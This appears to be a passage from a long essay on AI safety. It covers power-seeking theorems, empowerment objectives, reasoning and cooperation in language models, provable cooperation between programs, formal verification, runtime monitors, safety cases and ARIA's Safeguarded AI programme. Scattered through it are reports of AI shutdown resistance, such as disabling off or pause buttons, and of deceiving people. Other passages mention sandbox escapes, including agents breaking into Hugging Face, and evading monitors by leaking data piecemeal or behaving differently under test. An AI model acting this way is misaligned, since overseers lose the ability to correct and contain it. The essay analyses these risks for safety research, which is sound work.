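An agent can have a reason to keep its options open even without an entropic objective. Suppose an AI can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we give the ten outcomes rewards at random, the best one is among the nine in 90% of cases. In those cases, an AI that maximised its reward would have a reason to stay on, whatever the reward was for.

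The AI researcher Alexander Turner and several colleagues have proved general theorems of this kind, known as power-seeking theorems. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) says this work suggests that most reward functions favour keeping more choices open. The theorems count reward functions, but developers don't choose rewards at random, and trained systems don't always find the best policy. So the 90% in the example isn't the probability that a real AI will resist being switched off.

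That qualification matters less with an entropic objective, because the agent seeks options by design. A designer who chose such an objective would be turning a common side effect into the goal. Whether other people benefit depends on how the agent can get its options, since it may trade with people or take what they have.

In a comment on *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"*, Jacob Cannell, an advocate of empowerment in AI, writes that in the extreme case, agents that care about the distant future as much as the present all have the same best plan, to "take control of the universe". Two selfish agents can't both carry out this plan. They might agree to divide things up or they might fight, and wanting the same thing doesn't determine which.

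### Do language models that reason more cooperate more?

The essay on attractors lists evidence that would change its author's mind, including experiments in which more intelligent AI systems defect more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports experiments close to this description, comparing ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

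One of their tests was a public goods game for four players. Each player either keeps their money or puts it into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among all four. If one player contributes £100, each of the four gets £50, so the contributor loses £50 although the group as a whole gains £100.

The ordinary model GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials, but in only 33% when Li and Shirado made it work through 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced contributions by about 58%. The researchers then compared pairs of models from four developers, with 100 trials for each game. Each model's cooperation rate is listed below.

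| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude's cooperation hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3 nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning. The developer made as much difference as reasoning did. These were one-round games, in which defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, so the reasoning models may simply have worked out the textbook answer.

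Li and Shirado therefore also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. The prompt didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it benefited from their contributions while contributing less itself. GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

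More reasoning made several models from early 2025 less cooperative. This counts against the idea that more reasoning reliably produces more cooperation, and it bears on the premise that a more capable agent will see why it should cooperate. It doesn't show that reasoning always reduces cooperation, because Claude changed little. Developers have since replaced all these models, and none of them had an entropic objective.

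### Maximising other people's options

If an agent that maximises its own options may harm people, a designer could have it maximise people's options instead. Cannell argues for this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He says that people disagree about what they ultimately want, but nearly everyone's long-term goals are easier to achieve with more health, wealth, knowledge and power. An AI could help people get these without a detailed model of human values. A selfish AI already needs a way to estimate its own empowerment, so designers could build an altruistic one by applying the same calculation to someone else.

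In the pendulum simulation, Shah and colleagues made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent then got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could never do so when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

But an assistant can misjudge what gives a person more options. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained an assistant to increase the choices of a "leader" in a grid. With a long enough planning horizon, it opened a door and moved aside so that the leader could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With the same objective but a shorter horizon, it blocked the leader's path, because a tunnel offers fewer choices than open floor.

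Cannell concedes that selfish and altruistic AIs would look alike at first, since both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources. People might therefore be unable to tell from an AI's early words and actions which kind they had built. He suggests testing it in a simulated world or examining its internal workings instead.

One commenter on Cannell's essay objects that an AI that wants to empower him would want him to accumulate money and never spend it. It might also brainwash him into being more ambitious, since that would increase his future power. Cannell replies that a capable AI could make the money more easily than it could change him. He also suggests adjusting how much the AI values the near future, and using learned human values for short-term matters. The first reply holds only if making money is in fact easier. The last suggestion brings back the problem of learning values,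 which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

*Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* proposes maximising the diversity of states in the whole universe instead, partly so that an AI would tolerate people who make poor use of their opportunities, such as someone who goes to live in the mountains. But a universe can have very diverse states without containing that person. In his comments on it, Cannell says he doesn't yet know how best to combine the empowerment of many people.

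Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a formula for doing so. For each person and each goal g that she might have, let V(g) be the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

A choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more, so a choice between two coin tosses with four different results gives her 0 bits. The formula also accounts for human error, so the AI offers her fewer choices if extra ones would confuse her enough to reduce her power. This partly solves the problem of the 1,024 ringtones.

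The AI's score for a moment is higher when the sum of 2^(−W) over all people is lower. Its own power matters only as a means of lowering that sum. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI took away one person's last choice, her term alone would rise to 1, so no increase in the other person's power could make up for it.

The formula does allow other transfers. If one person has 5 bits and another has 1, the sum is about 0.53. If they have 3 and 2 bits instead, it is about 0.38, which is better. The AI would therefore cut the first person from 32 options to 8 to raise the second from 2 to 4. Some people would call that fair, and others would call it theft. Heitzig and Potham say openly that they chose the formula because it is averse to inequality, so the value judgement is explicit but still there.

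In a test of the idea on a small grid, a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, without information about her goal. The test included only one person, so it didn't involve any conflict between people.

Their analysis also revealed less welcome incentives. The AI would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help, and might also disable a pause button if it considered itself very helpful. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that increased their total power. Heitzig and Potham say it's unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise aggregate human power. That reasoning holds only if the formula captures everything that matters about power, and they recommend against maximising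 it fully in case it doesn't. They also call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

### When helping one person harms another

Yang and colleagues studied how the objective affects people it leaves out. Their simulated grids contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment, defined as the information that the user's actual actions carry about later states. The assistant "disempowers" the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

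This happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. A more capable assistant wasn't always worse, since it could sometimes find a way to help the user without affecting the bystander.

They also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. Suppose some actions help the user but each cause the bystander a loss of at least δ_B, and the assistant chooses them more often than the reference assistant does, by a total of at least η. If the bystander gains at most ε from everything else, and ηδ_B is greater than ε, the bystander ends up worse off. The theorem is correct, but it amounts to saying that the losses exceed the gains, and a designer can't use it to work out how often an assistant will choose such actions.

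The percentages are not a forecast for real assistants, because Yang and colleagues designed the grids to bring out this kind of conflict. They do show that harm can be common even when nobody intends it. The flock of a hundred agents is an example. When Shah and colleagues set the other agents to maximise a single leader's empowerment, the leader flew one way and the rest lined up and flew the other, giving up their own freedom of direction to preserve the leader's.

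### A proof of cooperation that succeeds

People have proved that certain agents will cooperate, even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents are computer programs, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses.

The simplest example is a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is highly fragile. If someone adds a harmless comment to one copy, the other will defect against it.

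*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) uses programs that prove things about each other instead of comparing text. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof in a formal theory T that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument that two FairBots cooperate. This isn't obvious, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

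1. If T proves C, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so T can prove it. In symbols, T ⊢ (Prov(C) → C).
3. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves C.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem, which prevented an agent from approving its successor, guarantees cooperation here. The programs still cooperate if one has an added comment, because T can prove that the comment doesn't change what the program does.

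If both players use FairBot, neither can gain by switching to another program. With the payoffs used earlier, two FairBots get 3 points each. If T proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 point. A program that cooperates with it gets at most 3.

The proof succeeds because it has premises that the argument about open futures lacks:

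1. The game is fixed. Each player has two choices and known payoffs, and can't do anything outside the game, such as seizing the other's computer.
2. Each program can read the other's code, and that code is what actually runs.
3. Both programs follow FairBot's rule, or one for which a similar proof works.
4. T is strong enough for Löb's theorem to apply and proves only true statements.
5. The programs have enough time to find the proof. FairBot, as described, can search for ever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops a version of the theorem for programs with limited resources.

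The third premise is essential. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, even if they can read each other's code, because either would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating alone. Being able to read the code makes cooperation possible, but the programmers still have to choose a rule that uses this ability.

An AI and a person don't meet these conditions. The person has no source code to show. The AI's weights may be public, but nobody can yet use a large language model's weights to prove what it will do. An AI that maximises its own options also follows a different rule from FairBot's. It will cooperate when that gives it more options, so a proof that it always cooperates would have to cover every situation it could face.

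## Guarantees that remain available

An AI in general use doesn't meet the conditions under which two FairBots provably cooperate. Engineers can still prove something about such a system if they choose a narrower property, cover fewer situations, simplify the design or accept a probability instead of certainty, though each of these concessions has a drawback.

| Concession | Example of what people can establish | Price |
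|---|---|---|
| Narrower property | A drug pump never exceeds its dose limit | No protection against the wrong drug |
| Limited situations | A classifier gives the same answer for every change of up to 2/255 to one image | No guarantee for larger changes or other images |
| Simpler design | A small operating-system kernel does only what its specification allows | Fewer features and years of work |
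| Probability | A system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, with 95% confidence | Some failures remain, and the rate can change with the conditions |

### Software designed for proof

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of a simpler design. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may run and communicate. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match an abstract specification of what the kernel may do.

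The method is called refinement. The specification might describe the programs waiting to run as a simple list, while the C code stores them as records linked by memory addresses. The proof shows that every operation on the records changes the list in a way the specification allows. Any invariant that holds for everything the specification allows therefore holds for the code.

The team designed the kernel with this proof in mind. They avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as pointers to a function's local variables. They also made the kernel respond to interrupts mainly at chosen points, so the proof doesn't have to consider an interruption after every instruction. Engineers who make choices like these give up completeness, which is one way to deal with Agarwal's trilemma. Melo and colleagues similarly advise combining only proved parts.

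Klein and colleagues state that the 2009 proof assumes that the compiler translates the C code correctly, the hardware behaves as described, and the hand-written assembly code and start-up code are correct. Other researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C. The hardware assumption can still fail. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of memory can change bits in the next row.

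The proof has nevertheless been useful outside the laboratory. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, testers spent a long time attacking real systems, including a helicopter, that contained seL4 and other verified components. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, reports in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (2026) that the components withstood the attacks, which is evidence that the proof's assumptions were close enough to the truth. But the original proof took about 20 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

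An AI could run as a program on the seL4 kernel, which would stop it from writing to another program's memory without permission, regardless of how the AI worked internally. The kernel would not control what the AI did with the permissions it had.

### A proved safeguard around an unproved AI

Engineers can often prove a limit on an AI's actions without proving anything about the AI. Ammann describes a three-part system: a main controller, a runtime monitor that checks what the main controller proposes, and a backup controller that takes over when the check fails. The engineers prove a property of the whole system.

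Suppose a warehouse cart must not cross a painted line. The cart moves only forwards, and full braking slows it by 4 metres per second every second. An AI is the main controller. Let v be the cart's speed and d its distance from the line. Full braking stops the cart in v²/8 metres, so the invariant is v²/8 ≤ d. Every half-second, the system does the following.

1. The AI proposes how much to speed up or slow down.
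2. The monitor calculates what v and d would be half a second later.
3. If those values satisfy the invariant, the cart does what the AI proposed.
4. If they don't, the backup controller brakes fully for the next half-second.

The invariant holds at the start if the cart begins far enough away. Step 3 preserves it because the monitor checks it first. Step 4 preserves it because each metre of full braking shortens the remaining stopping distance by exactly one metre. If v²/8 ≤ d, d is never negative, so the cart never crosses the line.

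For example, at 8 metres per second the cart needs 8 metres to stop. If it is 12 metres from the line and the AI proposes to keep going at the same speed, it will be 8 metres away after half a second, which is just enough, so the monitor allows it. If the AI then proposes to keep the same speed again, the cart would end up 4 metres away and still need 8 metres to stop, so the backup controller brakes instead. Half a second later the cart is moving at 6 metres per second, needs 4.5 metres to stop, and has exactly 4.5 metres left.

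Like the drug pump's dose limit, this guarantee holds whatever the AI proposes. But the backup controller will sometimes stop the cart when the AI has a good reason to continue.

The monitor can't detect a failure of its assumptions. On a wet floor the brakes might slow the cart by only 2 metres per second every second. At 8 metres per second the cart would then need 16 metres to stop, so if it began braking 8 metres from the line, it would overshoot by 8 metres. The monitor also can't detect anything its model leaves out, such as a person standing on the near side of the line or a cart full of the wrong medicine.

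Safeguards of this kind are harder to build for language-model agents, which use tools such as email and databases. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring is the only method of verifying such agents that has demonstrated use in production. But monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, agents did not reliably complete their tasks safely even when most of their individually unsafe actions were intercepted.

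The cart's monitor checks only the next half second, yet its guarantee lasts indefinitely, because the stopping distance captures everything about the future that affects whether the cart will cross the line. Nobody has an equivalent of the stopping distance for most of what a language-model agent does. For example, a monitor that blocks an agent from emailing a confidential report may let it send the report one harmless-looking sentence at a time.

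### Physical limits

Software safeguards can have bugs, and an attacker may be able to change them. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes using hardware instead to limit a robot's speed, force and reach, much as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software is doing. For example, an 80-centimetre arm bolted to the floor can't touch somebody 2 metres away, even if an attacker controls all its software.

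Young presents this as a concept still in development and asks whether physical limits could also make verification easier. For the cart, they do. If the motor can't drive it faster than 2 metres per second, it never needs more than half a metre to stop, and it travels at most 1 metre between checks. The monitor then only has to brake whenever the line is within 1.5 metres. It doesn't have to measure the speed or predict the effect of the AI's proposal, so the engineers have less to verify.

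Guarantees based on physical limits still depend on a model of the environment. A robot arm's limited reach doesn't protect a person 2 metres away if the arm can throw a spanner. Young points out that nobody can persuade or trick a circuit breaker, but an AI might persuade a person to remove it. A limit strict enough to prevent all injury may also stop a robot from doing useful work, such as lifting a patient. An AI that gives advice or writes software can do harm without exerting any force.

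### "Guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to prove much more than a limit on a cart or a robot arm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
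2. a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
3. a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The world model and the safety specification correspond to E and P in the lift example. The specification can be probabilistic. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing.

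A world model can also account for uncertainty. If the engineers don't know whether the warehouse floor is wet, they can assume only that the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second. The invariant becomes v²/4 ≤ d, and the proof holds whether the floor is wet or dry. But a cart moving at 8 metres per second must then start braking 16 metres from the line, even on a dry floor. For a system that affects patients or voters, assumptions broad enough to be true might rule out almost every action.

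Andrew Dickson (2024) criticised both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world where harm happens. Engineers proved that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but not that the lander would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so by these figures perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but does not guarantee a landing.

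As a general objection to verification, this repeats Fetzer's, and Barwise's reply that people can gather evidence that a model fits the world still works. The objection is stronger against anyone who promises a guarantee about physical events that needs no such evidence.

Dickson then argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the data a model would need. He says that to prove a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful, we would have to simulate how a new virus affects a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain in the same detail would take up more than a million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in the talk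 *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what the proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

According to a reply posted with Dickson's essay, he attacks a harder problem than the one his opponents set. One of their examples is a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The machine could check every order against a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it does so wouldn't require simulating a body.

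The reply is right about that example, but the guarantee is much narrower. The machine would still make a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and a customer could order two harmless-looking fragments from different companies and join them. Dickson also quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as hoping to keep the "risk of harmful applications" below a set bound. That goal covers unlisted pathogens, so his objection to it still applies.

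Dickson also objects that AI won't remove these obstacles in time. He accepts that it will help to prove theorems, but thinks that modelling is harder and that major help will come only with superintelligence, if at all. Supporters of verification reply that AI is quickly getting better at formal mathematics, so the past rarity of verified systems is weak evidence about the future. They were right that AI would get better at proofs, but the ability to prove theorems quickly doesn't give an AI a model of how a virus behaves in the body.

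Dickson's last objection is that a customer can check a company's proof that its chatbot is harmless, but can't tell whether the system answering her over the internet is the one the proof describes. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann treats confirming the system's identity as an open problem and mentions several lines of work that might help, including cryptographic methods that let someone check a claim without seeing confidential details.

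### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on trying to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple launched its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

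In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity.

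Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware. This goal is more achievable but different, since a verified firewall protects a power station from a hostile AI without making the AI less hostile.

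ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified systems, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. A further call for proposals opened in September 2026. Teams funded through it will work in eight-week cycles, and Innovate UK Business Connect says a central team will try to break each verified system.

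Most of the results ARIA has described so far are groundwork. It funded 22 theory projects to develop languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and its *Funded projects* page marked at least seven as closed by late September. A project on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work, and is now working with companies. ARIA still describes AI systems with quantitative guarantees in critical areas as something it intends to demonstrate, so the programme hasn't yet provided the example that would answer Dickson.

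### Bounding the failure rate by testing

When nobody can write a good enough world model, testing can still bound how often a system fails. Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So if all n tests pass, we can say with 95% confidence that

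p ≤ 3/n.

If a system passes all 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in those three million raises the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

"95% confidence" means that a system whose true failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

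The calculation requires only a way to recognise a failure, and tests that are independent and drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. It works without a specification of everything people value, a model of the world or access to the AI's weights.

Test prompts can easily fail to be independent. A developer might produce three million of them by rewording 1,000 questions in 3,000 ways each. If the AI handles either every version of a question correctly or none of them, the prompts amount to only 1,000 independent tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

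Developers can also undermine the calculation by adapting to the results. Suppose they test 20 versions of an AI, each with a failure rate at the limit, and release the first one that passes every test. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. To avoid this, they would have to run new tests on the version they chose.

Users adapt too. Suppose that one prompt in ten million contains an odd phrase that always makes the AI fail. Three million random tests have about a 74% chance of missing it. If they find no failures, testers may conclude that the AI fails less than once in a million prompts, and they will be correct. But after the release, someone discovers the phrase and posts it online, and soon 1% of prompts contain it. The failure rate has then risen 100,000-fold to 1%, although the AI hasn't changed.

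A developer can allow for such changes. If no kind of event has a probability more than ε higher in use than in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 3/n + ε. But if ε is 1%, this limit stays above 1% however many tests the developer runs. A reliable value of ε is hard to find for a system that people attack or learn to exploit. It is also hard to find for an AI that can tell when someone is testing it, because it may behave differently in tests than in use.

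### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case combines different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about the sandbox (the isolated environment that contains the AI), test results for the AI and an expert's opinion of the staff who monitor it. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill people.

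For example, a company might claim that training a new model won't harm anyone outside the company, and give three reasons:

1. the model rarely tries to do anything forbidden;
2. if it does try, the sandbox stops it from reaching the internet;
3. if the sandbox fails, monitors notice in time for staff to stop the run.

The company would then support each reason with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one type of evidence, alongside others such as expert assessment and forecasting.

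In a valid proof, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and no new discovery can change that. A safety case usually contains steps that only make the conclusion more likely, so a new fact can defeat it even if every premise is still true. For example, if a sandbox has withstood a month of attacks, it is reasonable to infer that it will contain the model, but that inference fails if a model finds a way out in the fifth week. Reviewers of a safety case therefore have to look for missing facts as well as mistakes.

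They also have to ask whether the protections are independent, as with the ecosystem of AI agents. A model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitors. Testing can't show that such a joint failure is as rare as one in a million, because that would take three million training runs, which nobody can carry out.

OpenAI proposed moving towards safety cases on 29 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In July, its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Earlier in September, another agent had slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It doesn't cover the use of the finished model. It has three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to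 make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes:

- Alignment training: developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- Containment: developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model they are training.
- Monitoring: a live system should detect dangerous actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run.

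OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has since introduced safety cases, trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the proposals would be enough but thought carrying them out fully would greatly improve on current practice.

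A proof could strengthen the second part of the proposal, although none of the three parts is itself a proof of safety. If engineers verified the software that isolates the sandbox, as others have verified seL4, reviewers could focus on the hardware, the configuration and the people who have access. The two escapes suggest that containment is a good place to use formal methods, since "no message leaves this network" is much easier to specify than "the model is aligned".

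### Proofs written by AI

The main practical objection to verifying more software has been the cost, which AI is now reducing. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind AI system described in *Nature* in November 2025, solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its solutions as proofs that a computer could check. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (August 2026) describes how one person, using a group of AI agents and ordinary consumer subscriptions, verified a whole technology stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture.

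Five weeks is far less than the 20 person-years that seL4 took, but the systems differ, and the strength of what was proved about each may differ too. A specialist in formal methods wrote the 2026 paper, measured the results personally, and does not claim that other people could match them. The results are good evidence that some experts can now produce machine-checked proofs much faster, but weaker evidence that other people can.

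People can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI, because a small proof checker, or trusted kernel, rejects any proof that contains a mistake. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple adds that a checker gives good feedback for training AI, because a model can't satisfy it by handling only the test cases.

The same division of labour can work for systems that learn. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence proves that a system has a given property, and it is hard to find but easy to check. For the two shops that copied each other's prices, the larger of the two price gaps is a certificate, because it shrinks by at least 10% a day whenever the coupling stays between 0 and 0.4. Ammann hopes AI will find certificates for much more complicated systems, such as a neural network that controls a power grid, while the checker remains small enough to trust.

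A proof checker can't check whether the specification is right. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the checker will accept the AI's proof that it does.

An AI could also write the specification, but someone would then have to check that it means what the user wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that current methods of translating ordinary language into formal statements usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, and warns that verification based on such translations can create false confidence. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so her programme is also funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such a tool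 might show the user the empty list and ask whether it is an acceptable result.

Engineers also need evidence for the environment model, because they can't deduce how slippery a warehouse floor is or how patients will respond to a medical adviser. Making proofs easier to produce does help when these assumptions change. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* points out that engineers used to have to redo much of a verification whenever the requirements changed, which made verification impractical for many projects. If an AI can repeat the work in a day, engineers can revise their assumptions more often.

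Someone still has to notice that the assumptions have changed. Ammann proposes monitors that compare what happens with what the environment model predicts. The cart could measure its braking, and if it slowed by only 2 metres per second every second instead of 4, it could switch to the more cautious limit. It is harder to build a monitor that detects when patients have learned to tailor their descriptions of symptoms to get the drug they want.
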